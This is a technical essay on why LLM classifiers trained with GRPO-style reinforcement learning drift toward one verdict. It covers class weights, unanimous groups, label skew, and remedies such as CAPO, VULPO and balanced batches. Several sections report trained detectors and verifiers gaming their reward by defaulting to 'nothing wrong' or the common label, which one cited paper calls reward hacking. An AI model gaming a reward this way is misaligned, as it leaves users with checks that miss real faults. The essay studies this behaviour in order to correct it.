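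A class weight that isn't cancelled out multiplies the effective weight rather than replacing it. Without standardisation, an unsafe message that the model classifies correctly 95% of the time, with a class weight of 5, counts for 0.24. That is about the same as a safe message with a weight of 1 that the model gets right half the time. At this point in training, a designer who asked for a ratio of five to one gets roughly one to one, and the ratio changes as the model gets better or worse at either class.

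### When a class becomes unanimous

A class weight can't help when a group is unanimous, because the advantages are zero whether the trainer applies the weight before or after standardisation. If each rollout is right with probability ρ, the chance of such a group is:

ρ^G + (1 − ρ)^G

Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick report that 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64 were unanimous on the same maths problems. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of 4 in one training run on school maths and found that 69% were unanimous (55% all wrong and 14.5% all right). In their own runs, He and colleagues measured rates of 28% to 45%, and they note that loss and accuracy curves can look normal while this happens.

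In a classifier, one class can become unanimous well before the other. Suppose a filter trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages in groups of 8, and is right in 99% of runs on safe messages and 70% of runs on unsafe ones. About 92% of the safe groups are unanimous, compared with 6% of the unsafe groups. Averaged over all groups, including the unanimous ones, an unsafe message pushes the model about 16 times as hard as a safe one under GRPO. (These figures are an illustration.)

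Most of the training signal then favours the verdict "unsafe". The model can respond by learning what makes those messages unsafe, which is harmless, or by saying "unsafe" more often about every message. The safe messages provide almost no signal against this second response until the model starts to get them wrong. Their groups then contain both right and wrong verdicts again, and training on them favours "safe". This limits the drift, but only after the false positive rate has risen.

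DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more cases until the batch is full. In the example, about 92% of the groups in such a batch would concern unsafe messages. Because the discarded groups contributed no gradient, removing them makes the model change faster but leaves the balance between the classes as uneven as before.

Nie and colleagues propose replacing the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct rollout always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Training would then keep reinforcing the verdict for a class that the model always gets right, and a class weight would scale these advantages in full. The fixed reference raised accuracy on school maths from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of 4, but only from 81.7% to 85.8% with groups of 8, so it matters most when groups are small. None of this work trained a classifier with two verdicts.

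Heckel and colleagues tried rules that favour cases the model fails. One divides each centred reward by the success rate, so a wrong rollout gets −1 even when the whole group is wrong. A group with only correct rollouts still gives no signal. The rule helped models that began with very low accuracy on maths and made no notable difference to models that had already gone through SFT. In a classifier, it would give more weight to whichever class the model currently gets wrong and do nothing to preserve accuracy on the other.

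### A toy model of the drift

A deliberately crude model shows how the label mix and the class weights combine. It is an illustration, not a description of any real system. Imagine a filter that can't tell one case from another. A single parameter θ sets the probability q that it says "positive", and q is the same for every case:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A share π of the training cases is positive, where π stands for a proportion and not the constant 3.14.

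On a positive case, the right verdict is "positive", so the success rate is q and training raises θ. On a negative case, the success rate is 1 − q and training lowers θ. The effective weight has the same value for q and for 1 − q, so under GRPO one positive case and one negative case push equally hard in opposite directions. With this formula for q, the direction part of each update is exactly +1 or −1, which leaves only the sizes to add up. The average push on θ is:

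π√(q(1 − q)) − (1 − π)√(q(1 − q)) = (2π − 1)√(q(1 − q))

The square root is never negative, so the sign of the push depends only on π. The filter drifts toward labeling every case positive if more than half of the training cases are positive, and toward labeling every case negative if fewer than half are. The reward gaps don't appear in the formula. In small groups the average push is weaker than the square root suggests, but it weakens equally for both classes and its direction stays the same.

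Without standardisation, the reward gaps w₊ for positive cases and w₋ for negative cases come back, and the push is:

q(1 − q)[πw₊ − (1 − π)w₋]

The filter now drifts toward "positive" when π is greater than w₋/(w₊ + w₋). This is the decision threshold from the previous section with the base rate in place of p, as expected for a model that has no other information about a case.

Training with and without standardisation can push the same filter to opposite extremes. The previous section's filter was trained on data with 20% unsafe messages, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a false alarm and −9 for a miss. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts is therefore 10 for unsafe messages and 2 for safe ones. Without standardisation, the bracket is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = +0.4, and the filter learns to flag everything, as the designer's rewards imply. Under GRPO, the factor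 is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the filter learns to clear everything. Applying weights of 10 and 2 after standardisation would restore the first result. Class-balanced batches would set π to one half and remove the average drift under GRPO.

*RULE* (2025), which describes training a model to refuse some questions and answer others, says that normalising within groups reduces the tendency of the larger class to dominate the updates. The toy model also qualifies this claim. Standardisation stops a class from dominating through larger rewards, but it doesn't correct for differences in class size, so in this model a class with four times as many cases still contributes four times as much to the updates.

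The model cannot tell cases apart. A real classifier can do so for many cases, so its success rates on the two classes can rise together, and the drift can settle at a balance between the classes instead of running to an extreme. The model also omits the written reasoning, format bonuses, the cap on each update and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Its single parameter forces every case to share the same tilt, whereas Bay and Yearick's simulation gave each prompt its own parameter, so training on one prompt could not tilt the answers to another. A language model lies somewhere between the two, and experiments are needed to measure how far its tilt spreads from one case to the next.

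## When one verdict earns reward more easily

The toy filter in the previous section has no average drift under GRPO when half of its training cases are positive. That result assumes a correct verdict earns the same reward in both classes and takes no extra work. Many detectors have to do more for one verdict than for the other. A hallucination detector earns the full reward on a text without hallucinations by returning an empty list, but when there is a hallucination, it has to mark the right words. A vulnerability detector may likewise have to name the type of flaw, while "safe" needs no further detail. Training can then tilt the model toward "nothing wrong here" even when the labels are balanced and both verdicts have the same maximum reward.

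In a hypothetical example, a detector produces 8 rollouts for a clean text and 8 for a text with one hallucinated phrase. In each group, 4 rollouts return an empty list and 4 mark something. An empty list earns a reward of 1 on the clean text. Every other answer earns the F1 score of the marked words, and only one rollout for the second text marks roughly the right phrase.

| | Clean text | Faulty text |
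|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the 4 empty answers | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rewards of the 4 non-empty answers | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 |
| Group mean | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average advantage of an empty answer | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| Average advantage of a non-empty answer | −1.00 | +0.38 |

Over the two texts together, empty lists average +0.31 and non-empty ones −0.31, so training makes empty lists more likely. On the faulty text, the three rollouts that marked the wrong words get −0.38 each, the same as the four that marked nothing, although those three were right that the text had an error. Success earns +2.65, but only one of the four rollouts that marked anything succeeded.

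The low average reward on the faulty text is not what causes this. If all four non-empty answers had earned 0.2, their average would be the same as now, but standardisation would give each of them +1. The tilt comes from how unevenly the rewards fall. When half of the group is empty, the average advantage of a non-empty answer on a faulty text is:

1 / √(1 + 2v)

Here v is the variance of the non-empty answers' rewards divided by the square of their mean. In the example, the variance is 0.12 and the mean is 0.2, so v is 3 and the result is 0.38. If a detector located errors consistently, v would be close to zero and the two texts would affect its training about equally strongly.

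Leaving out standardisation makes the imbalance worse. The average advantage is then +0.5 for an empty answer on the clean text and +0.1 for a non-empty one on the faulty text, so the ratio rises from about 2.6 to one to five to one. The threshold formula also shows the imbalance. If marking something in a faulty text earns s on average, the reward gap is s for faulty texts and 1 for clean ones, so the threshold is 1/(1 + s). When s is 0.2, the detector earns the most reward by marking something only if the probability of an error is above 83%. As it gets better at locating errors, s rises and the threshold falls toward one half.

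Faulty texts also produce more groups with no signal. If none of the 8 rollouts correctly marks even one word, all the rewards are zero and the group gives no signal. Suppose each non-empty answer has a one-in-four chance of hitting the phrase. If a group has four non-empty answers, they all miss about 32% of the time. If it has only two, both miss about 56% of the time. A detector that already returns mostly empty lists therefore learns less from faulty texts, while a clean text gives a signal whenever the group contains both empty and non-empty answers.

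### Falling recall in hallucination detection

In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this tilt in a real detector trained with the reward from the example above. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark of summaries, answers to questions and articles written from structured data, in which people marked the hallucinated spans. Hallucinated text is the positive class and the scores count characters, so recall is the share of hallucinated characters that the detector marks.

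They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using groups of 16 rollouts. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they had no reasoning examples for the model to imitate. The training set held 5,534 texts with hallucinations and 6,725 without. They weighted the hallucinated texts more heavily to balance the classes, so the label mix can't explain a drift toward "no hallucination".

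Su and colleagues used the untrained model's answers to calculate the average advantage that GRPO would assign to each verdict. "No hallucination" had the higher average for all three kinds of text. Among the articles written from data, hallucinated texts outnumber clean ones by more than two to one, so a surplus of clean texts can't explain the higher average there. They say that the extra reward is independent of correctness, but this can only be true of the average, because an empty list on a hallucinated text earns 0, the lowest possible reward, and so never has a positive advantage.

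During training, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell, a pattern the paper calls reward hacking. Recall was 12.3% in the untrained model and 47.3% in the final one, so it must have risen steeply before it fell. The final figures come from the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so they may not show the full decline.

Their remedy is Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), which multiplies the advantage of every rollout on a clean text by 0.5. They apply the factor after standardisation, because standardisation would cancel a smaller reward for correct empty lists. They chose 0.5 using validation data. In the invented example, CAPO cuts the average advantage of an empty answer from +0.31 to +0.06.

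| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average of the three kinds of text | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 16.2 | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| SFT | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| CAPO | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

GRPO's recall is about the same as that of SFT, the usual alternative, but lower than the same model could have reached. CAPO's 51.2% gives some idea of what was possible. The tilt is easier to see in the amount of text each model marks relative to the amount that is truly hallucinated, which is recall divided by precision. Calculated roughly from averages, this ratio is 87% for SFT, 73% for GRPO and 81% for CAPO.

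Most of CAPO's gain came from the articles written from data, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4 and recall from 48.8% to 54.9%. On summaries, CAPO's F1 was slightly lower than GRPO's (50.9 against 51.2).

### Changing the reward without standardisation

Su and colleagues also tried the other way of keeping a class weight. They left out standardisation and set the reward for a correct empty list to γ instead of 1. The first two columns of numbers below apply the same change to the invented example, and the last three show Su and colleagues' results.

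| γ | Example: empty answer on the clean text | Example: non-empty answer on the faulty text | Measured F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.10 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |

In the paper's results, a higher γ lowers recall and raises precision, as expected, because a higher reward for empty lists produces more empty lists. The paper's text says the opposite, which is probably a slip.

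The paper also says that these runs did worse overall than standard GRPO, and concludes that standardisation is crucial. But the run with γ at 0.5 had a higher F1 than GRPO (54.7 against 54.2), though still lower than CAPO. The paper tested only three settings, and a value between 0.1 and 0.5 might have matched CAPO. The experiment gives stronger evidence that γ controls the tilt than that standardisation is necessary.

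### A second test of CAPO

*SOPO* gives a cleaner comparison, because its GRPO and CAPO runs began from the same SFT checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It also uses RAGTruth, but pools the characters from all texts instead of averaging across the three kinds of text. In addition, it scores whole-text verdicts on whether a text contains any hallucination.

| Qwen3-4B | Span precision | Span recall | Whole-text precision | Whole-text recall |
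|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 | 59.9 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

This time GRPO's recall is about 5 points below SFT's on both measures. The SFT model flags 3% more texts than actually contain a hallucination, while the GRPO model flags 8% fewer and the CAPO model 2% more. CAPO therefore almost eliminated the tilt in whole-text verdicts.

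But CAPO did not make the detector noticeably better. Over 10 test runs of each trained model, span F1 averaged 59.75 for CAPO and 59.49 for GRPO, and whole-text F1 was 83.03 for both. CAPO traded one kind of error for the other at about the same overall accuracy, which is useful if the operator didn't want the tilt. These averages make the 1.7-point gain reported by Su and colleagues look less dependable. The runs tested only one trained model per method, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

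*SOPO* also raises a mathematical objection to CAPO. Standardised advantages in a group average zero, and multiplying them by factors that depend on the rollout can shift that average and destabilise training. The objection is sound for factors that differ between rollouts, such as a penalty for long answers, and a run that applied such a penalty after standardisation did become unstable. It doesn't apply to CAPO, because all rollouts on a clean text get the same factor of 0.5, so their advantages still average zero.

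SOPO keeps the basic span-F1 reward and adds a teacher, a larger language model that is given the correct answer. When the detector's answer scores below 0.6, the teacher sometimes identifies the first faulty step in its reasoning and adds a leading question, without revealing the answer. The detector then tries again, for up to six turns. Its reward is the average over the turns, reduced by a further 20% for each extra turn. This penalty still has an effect after standardisation because rollouts in the same group can take different numbers of turns.

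The argument for these hints is that a single F1 score is a poor guide to what went wrong, because it combines whether the detector found the error, whether it found all of it and where it drew the boundaries. *SOPO* notes that when a phrase is only a few words long, a boundary that is off by one token can cut the reward from 1.0 to 0.2. Swings this large in the reward make v large in the formula above.

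The hints did help the model locate errors. Span F1 averaged 63.34 out of 100, and on one group of very short errors it was 55.7, compared with 30.9 for GRPO. SOPO kept its gain in span F1 when limited to the same amount of computation as GRPO (62.96), but its 0.69-point lead in whole-text F1 was then too small to distinguish from zero. The tilt in whole-text verdicts mostly remained, since SOPO still flags 7% fewer texts than actually contain a hallucination. A designer who wants both benefits could try adding CAPO's class factor to SOPO, but the reported results don't include that combination.

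### Naming the type of a vulnerability

In vulnerability detection, the easy verdict is "safe". In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on C and C++ functions, with "vulnerable" as the positive class. Every vulnerable function came with its patched version, so the labels were balanced. Starting from an SFT model, they first tried two simple rewards under GRPO. One was given just for a correct verdict, and the other for naming the right type of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. With the second reward, the model learned to call every sample safe.

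The arithmetic is the same as for hallucinations. Suppose 4 of 8 rollouts on a vulnerable function end in the verdict "safe", and only one of the other 4 has the right vulnerability type. The "vulnerable" rollouts have an average advantage of +0.38, however large the reward for the one success is.

In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues examined 138 answers in which the untrained Qwen3-4B had correctly called code vulnerable, and only 16 of them named the right type of vulnerability. At that rate, if rollouts were independent, 4 "vulnerable" rollouts would all name the wrong type about 61% of the time, making the group unanimous. The model in the reward experiment had already gone through SFT, so its success rate was probably somewhat higher.

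VULPO, the training method that Li and colleagues propose, changes both the reward and the weight of each class. The new reward gives 0.4 for a correct verdict, 0.2 for finding the relevant code and 0.4 for explaining the cause. A second language model judges all three against the public description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. A wrong verdict earns −0.4 and no partial credit.

The last two parts also apply to patched code. The model has to explain how the added code prevents the flaw to earn the full reward, and answering "safe" without an explanation earns only 0.4 out of 1. This reduces the difference in difficulty between the verdicts, whereas CAPO leaves that difference in place and gives the easier verdict less influence.

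VULPO also gives vulnerable samples a label weight greater than 1. Li and colleagues call this reward scaling, but in their training objective the weight multiplies the advantage:

label weight × sample weight × (reward − group mean)

The formula does not divide by the standard deviation, so the label weight does not cancel out, whether it multiplies the rewards or the advantages. They dropped the division for a different reason, arguing that it can give easy samples too much influence and hard ones too little. The sample weight also gives hard samples more influence, since it is about 1 when half the rollouts are right and grows as fewer are right.

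They tested the two weights separately and together. A test pair is a vulnerable function and its patched version, and the model answers each pair 8 times. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that are right about both functions, and Pass@8 is the share of pairs with at least one such attempt.

| Weights used | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.91 | 44.87 | 36.67 |
| Label weight only | 20.58 | 47.21 | 38.52 |
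| Sample weight only | 20.13 | 46.19 | 37.33 |
| Both | 22.60 | 53.91 | 40.09 |

The label weight adds 0.7 points to Pass@1 when used alone. When combined with the sample weight, it adds 2.5 points to Pass@1 and 7.7 to Pass@8. The gain may be larger in combination because the two weights interact, but it could also be partly luck, since each setting has only one result. In a separate test, raising the label weight helped up to a point and then made the model worse.

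This comparison doesn't report recall and the false positive rate separately, so it can't show how much the label weight changed the tilt. Both rates can be calculated for the finished models, because the published results sort the pairs by which of the two functions the model flagged.

| Qwen3-4B after | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| SFT | 17.3% | 5.4% |
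| GRPO, reward for the verdict only | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| GRPO, reward from a rubric for each sample | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| VULPO | 28.0% | 11.6% |

The verdict-only row is the team's reconstruction of MARCO, another group's method, and the rubric row comes from *From SFT to RL*. The verdict-only model flags a smaller share of both classes than the SFT model does, which is consistent with a bias toward "safe". VULPO flags a larger share of both, but it also separates them better, since the gap between recall and the false positive rate grows from 12 points after SFT to 16. The rubric reward reaches the same 16-point gap without a label weight, which suggests that the finer reward accounts for most of the improvement.

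A "vulnerable" verdict counts toward recall in this table only if the model identifies the particular flaw that the patch fixed. Low recall therefore partly reflects failure to find the right flaw, and does not mean that the models nearly always said "safe". DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, said "vulnerable" in 5,527 of 6,560 answers about vulnerable code, or 84%, yet its recall by this standard is about 25%.

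### Whether finer rewards remove the tilt

Besides the verdict-only and weakness-type rewards, Li and colleagues tested two more detailed ones in *From SFT to RL*. In one, a judge model checked the root cause. The other, the rubric reward, used a separate marking scheme that a language model had written in advance for each sample.

With the type reward, performance fell sharply as the model came to call nearly everything safe. With the verdict-only reward, the model ended up worse than the SFT model it started from. Training was steadier with both finer rewards. The rubric was the more efficient of the two, but preparing it takes extra work and computation. These findings support the VULPO result but aren't independent of it, because all three of the paper's authors also worked on VULPO.

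The scoring somewhat favors the finer rewards. An answer about vulnerable code counts as right only if it finds the root cause, which is what those rewards train for. The verdict-only reward gives the model no reason to look for it. But the results do not seem to depend on one judge's quirks. When a different model scored the rubric-trained detector, Pass@1 changed only from 21.08 to 20.89.

Unequal difficulty doesn't fully explain the results either. If training with the type reward collapsed because naming the right type is much harder than saying "safe", training with the root-cause reward should have collapsed too, because finding the root cause is about equally hard. Instead, it stayed fairly stable. The breakdown of DeepSeek-R1's 5,527 correct "vulnerable" verdicts implies that about 1,906 found the root cause and about 1,907 named the right type. For the 138 answers from the untrained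 Qwen3-4B, the numbers are about 15 and 16.

One possible reason is that the type labels are less reliable. Li and colleagues note that vulnerability databases assign types inconsistently and that the categories overlap. A sound analysis can therefore earn the reward on one function and a penalty on a similar one, while answering "safe" on patched code always earns the reward. If so, correcting the type labels might prevent some of the collapse without any class weight. Training on corrected labels, with the reward otherwise unchanged, would test this.

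## When the training labels are skewed

A classifier can drift toward one verdict because that label is more common in its training data, even when both verdicts are equally easy to get right. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a model that has learned nothing about the cases can still raise its average reward by giving the common label more often.

Suppose 75% of a verifier's training cases are wrong solutions. Answering "true" or "false" at random earns 0.50 on average, while always answering "false" earns 0.75. A verifier that judges 70% of the solutions in each class correctly earns only 0.70, so it would earn more by ignoring the solutions and always answering "false". The best policy is to answer "true" only when the evidence favours a right solution by more than three to one. A weak verifier may never see evidence that strong.

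### A verifier that learned to answer "false"

About 75% of the solutions in Yang and colleagues' data were wrong, and during reinforcement learning their verifier quickly shifted until it labeled almost every solution "false". The problem went away when they sampled right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, and the reward and F1 of their 7-billion-parameter verifier then rose gradually through training.

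The skew may have come from how the researchers collected solutions. They kept solutions that a problem-solving model produced during its own training and removed those with duplicate final answers. Correct solutions to a problem all share one final answer, while wrong ones can have many, so this filtering would tend to make correct solutions scarcer.

Unequal difficulty explains this collapse less easily than it explains the drift in hallucination detectors, because the reward program checked only the final word, and "false" took no less work than "true". Standardisation can't explain it either, because Yang and colleagues trained without it. With equal rewards, the toy filter from the section on group-based training drifts toward the more common label with or without standardisation. Yang and colleagues had also removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which might have slowed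 the collapse.

The evidence that balancing fixed the problem is good but not conclusive, because the label mix may not have been the only change. The final training set also left out question–solution pairs with an accuracy rate of 60% or more, to emphasize correct answers that few attempts reach.

Training on the balanced set removed a tilt, and it also seems to have made the verifier better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The verifier's scores serve as weights when 16 solutions to a problem vote on the answer. With the smaller solver, of 1.5 billion parameters, a plain majority vote was right on 55.7% of problems. Weights from the SFT verifier gave 55.5%, and weights from the verifier after reinforcement learning gave 58.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, the figures were 61.8%, 62.2% and 63.0%. Removing a tilt that lowers every solution's score equally would hardly change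 which answer wins, so that alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

A tilt matters more when the system uses the scores to decide whether to answer. In one test, the system declined if the average score of the winning answer was below 0.20. With a verifier that always output "false", it would decline every question. Yang and colleagues' honesty score gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The system would therefore score 0 with this useless verifier, slightly better than a single attempt by the smaller solver, which scored −1.6 on a scale from −100 to 100.

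### Prosecution decisions with different training mixes

Lu and colleagues deliberately varied the label mix. Their task has three grounds for dropping a case: the evidence is insufficient, the law rules out liability (statutory non-prosecution), or the suspect committed a minor crime that needs no punishment (discretionary non-prosecution). They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, in seven separate runs of 2,000 cases each. In one run, each of the four labels made up 25% of the cases. In each of the other six, one non-prosecution label, the target, made up 40% or 55%, and the other three labels split the rest equally.

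They used DAPO, the variant of GRPO that also loosens the cap on how far an update can raise a rollout's probability, with groups of 8 rollouts. The reward was 1.0 for the right decision, 0.1 for a wrong decision in the right format and 0 for an answer the program couldn't read. They tested every model on the same 4,630 real decisions, with the labels in their natural proportions. The published scores imply that about 85% of these decisions were prosecutions.

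The over-prediction ratio in the table is recall divided by precision, the same measure of tilt as for the hallucination detectors.

| Target label | Model | Precision | Recall | Over-prediction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | Untrained | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Insufficient evidence | 55% of training | 0.08 | 0.91 | 11 |
| Discretionary | Untrained | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Discretionary | 55% of training | 0.14 | 0.95 | 7 |
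| Statutory | Untrained | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Statutory | 55% of training | 0.10 | 0.43 | 4 |

The untrained model gave all three labels too rarely. After training with 55% insufficient-evidence cases, it gave that label about 11 times as often as it should have.

The training reward alone would have looked like progress. When the target label makes up 55% of the cases, always giving that label earns 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 0.60. For insufficient evidence and discretionary non-prosecution, the reward reached about 0.65 to 0.70. If every answer was in the right format, 61% to 67% of the verdicts were right, not far above the 55% from always giving the target label.

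Lu and colleagues conclude that training strengthened a leaning the model already had and taught it no legal criteria. This fits the discretionary label well, because the published scores imply that the 55% model gave that label to as many as 70% of the cases that didn't deserve it and 95% of those that did. The conclusion fits the insufficient evidence label less well, because the model caught 91% of the true cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 30% of the others. A model that had learned only to repeat the label would flag true and false cases at the same rate.

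Even a skilled classifier would have over-predicted the insufficient-evidence label on this test set, where such cases seem to make up only 2% to 3%. A classifier ideally trained on data with 55% insufficient-evidence cases would apply the label whenever the likelihood ratio for it exceeded 9 to 11. In the test set, a case at that threshold has only about a 2% chance of truly having the label. Low precision on this test therefore can't show whether the model learned the criteria.

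### What the balanced run did

The run with 25% of each label is the best check on balancing, although it did not balance prosecution against non-prosecution. Three of the four labels mean dropping the case, so 75% of its training cases ended in non-prosecution, compared with about 15% of the test cases. If training had fully reached the best policy for that mix, the model should have dropped far too many test cases.

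The trained model's share of non-prosecution verdicts was about 9 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. About 2.6 of those points were correct verdicts and 6.6 were wrong. The trained model gave between about 0.7 and 1.2 times the true number of non-prosecution verdicts, while the untrained model gave at most half the true number.

| F1 on the test set | Untrained | 25% of each label |
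|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Discretionary | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Statutory | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| All four labels, pooled over cases | 0.86 | 0.81 |

After balanced training, the model therefore dropped roughly the right number of cases, but fewer than half of the cases it dropped should have been dropped. The model's starting point probably helped correct the total. Before training, it leaned heavily toward prosecution, and training lasted only about 60 steps, so training may have ended while the model was still shifting from favoring prosecution to favoring dropping cases.

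The runs with 40% show that a label's share doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The model dropped more than half of all test cases when 40% of the training labels were "insufficient evidence", but fewer than a third when 55% were. Most of the drop verdicts at 40% named one of the other two grounds. Lu and colleagues trained only one model per mix, so some of this may be chance.

### Why the statutory label behaved differently

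For statutory non-prosecution, the training reward stayed near 0.45 at every mix. Always answering "statutory" would have earned about 0.60 at the 55% mix, but the model didn't learn this shortcut. Recall rose only to 0.43, and precision still fell to 0.10.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the untrained model almost never proposes this ground, so almost no rollouts earn a reward for it. The test results don't fit that explanation well, because the untrained model found 27% of the statutory cases, a higher share than for either of the other grounds. A different form of the explanation could still hold if the model reliably recognised some kinds of statutory case and never recognised others, because the rollouts in each group would then all agree.

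The legal boundary can be narrow. In one of their examples, a village officer had invented compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. The law on corruption by state officials applies from 30,000 yuan, and a much stronger model wrongly recommended prosecution. The prosecutors decided that the officer's task fell under the law on company employees, which applies from 60,000 yuan, so there was no crime. A model that hasn't learned this distinction will probably get such a case wrong in all 8 rollouts. Counting the mixed groups for each label during training would test whether this was the cause.

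The experiment can't separate several possible causes of the tilt. Raising the target label to 55% also cut prosecution from 25% of the training cases to 15%, so either change could have caused it. Lu and colleagues didn't apply SFT to the same mixes, so the results don't show how much of the tilt comes from training by reward and how much from the data. The training cases also came from a commercial database, while the test cases came from public websites. Legal experts edited the test cases to remove phrases that gave away the decision, but the description of the training set doesn't include this step. If such phrases remained in the training cases, the model could have learned to rely on clues missing from the test.

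### Hospital readmissions and balanced batches

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* compares training with and without balancing. In one task, a model predicts from a discharge summary in the MIMIC database whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. Readmission is the positive class, with a base rate of 22%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained first by SFT on equal numbers of each label, then by reinforcement learning with either the natural mix of labels or a method called Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO).

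Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores. The macro-F1 scores and the 6% in the table are published, and the other numbers are approximate reconstructions from the published scores.

| | Macro-F1 | Share of "readmitted" verdicts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.620 | 23% | 42% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning without balancing | 0.586 | 6% | 18% | 67% |
| BD-GRPO | 0.652 | 18% | 40% | 50% |

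Without balancing, the model flagged about a quarter as many patients as were readmitted, and its macro-F1 fell below that of the SFT model it started from. Precision rose as recall fell, as happens when a classifier's threshold is raised, so the model may have kept much of its ability to distinguish patients who would be readmitted from those who wouldn't. BD-GRPO raised precision by about 10 points with little loss of recall, which suggests that the model got better at making this distinction.

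The collapsed model also scored best on one measure of explanation quality, which checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence in the record. The paper attributes this to the model's mostly negative verdicts, which are easier to support.

Leaving out balancing did almost no harm on the other two tasks. When the model judged whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, macro-F1 was 0.857 without balancing and 0.851 with it. When it predicted whether a conference accepted a paper, the scores were 0.823 and 0.825. Skew alone can't explain the difference between tasks, because the rarest label makes up only 11% of the contract data, half the share of readmissions in the readmission data.

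The difference makes sense if one compares the model's accuracy with that of a constant answer. On readmissions, average recall over the two classes was 64% even for the BD-GRPO model. A model with that accuracy in each class would be right 64% of the time, while always answering "not readmitted" is right 78% of the time. On the contracts, no constant answer can be right more than 78% of the time, and the trained model's average recall was 88%. On the conference papers, the limit for a constant answer is 63%, and the model's average recall was 83%. So readmissions, where the training collapsed, is the only one of these tasks on which a constant answer is the more accurate option.

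### Why equal batches can give unequal signal

Under GRPO, balancing the classes in a batch does not balance the training signal, because groups whose rollouts all reach the same verdict contribute nothing. At the start of reinforcement learning, only 28.5% of the readmission cases produced both right and wrong verdicts in 8 rollouts. A batch of 8 positive and 8 negative cases would therefore contain between four and five of these mixed groups on average. Even if both classes were equally likely to produce mixed groups, one class would supply at least twice as many as the other in about half of the batches. The paper reports that this made the model alternate between over-predicting one class and the other, which slowed training.

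BD-GRPO draws more candidates than it needs from each class, discards the unanimous groups and then keeps an equal number from each class. It reached its best performance three to five times sooner than balancing without the filter, though the final scores on readmissions were close (0.652 against 0.645). The unbalanced run also discarded unanimous groups, but it drew candidates without regard to class, so the common label could fill the batch.

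An equal quota for each class would also help the earlier filter that was right in 99% of runs on safe messages. Removing the unanimous groups left its batches with about 92% unsafe messages, and the quotas would bring that share back to half.

But the quota no longer equalizes the signal when the model has nearly mastered one class and not the other. BD-GRPO draws six times as many candidates as it needs, so for a quota of 8 safe messages it would draw 48. Only about 4 of those would produce mixed groups. The method would fill the remaining places with random safe messages, most of which would produce unanimous groups.

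### What an equal mix repairs

Sampling both labels equally removes the reward for favouring the common one, even under standard GRPO, where class weights in the reward cancel out. But to balance a set in which 75% of the solutions are wrong, a trainer has to drop two-thirds of the wrong ones or use each right one three times.

Equal sampling does nothing about unequal difficulty, which tilted the hallucination and vulnerability detectors even though their training classes were balanced.

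An equal mix also teaches the model a base rate of one half, which may be wrong where the model is used. The readmission model and the balanced prosecution model didn't over-predict the rarer outcome as a result, but one verifier may have. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve maths problems and to check its own solutions. They used no known answers, and instead treated the most common answer among the model's attempts as the right one. For each problem, half the checks they trained the model on were of solutions with the most common answer, labelled "correct", and half were of a solution with the rarest answer, labelled "incorrect".

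The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's checks rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, and from 12.9% to 58.8% on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. But the trained model solves only 14.6% of the AIME24 problems at the first attempt, so always answering "incorrect" would be right about 85% of the time on those attempts. If the accuracy test used those attempts, the model judged between 27% and 56% of them correct, roughly two to four times the true share.

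The untrained model was far worse, accepting at least 80% of its solutions when only about 5% were right. The remaining tilt may come from the equal mix or from very hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. Pan and colleagues use the verifier to filter out such problems, but some would get through and teach the model to accept errors.

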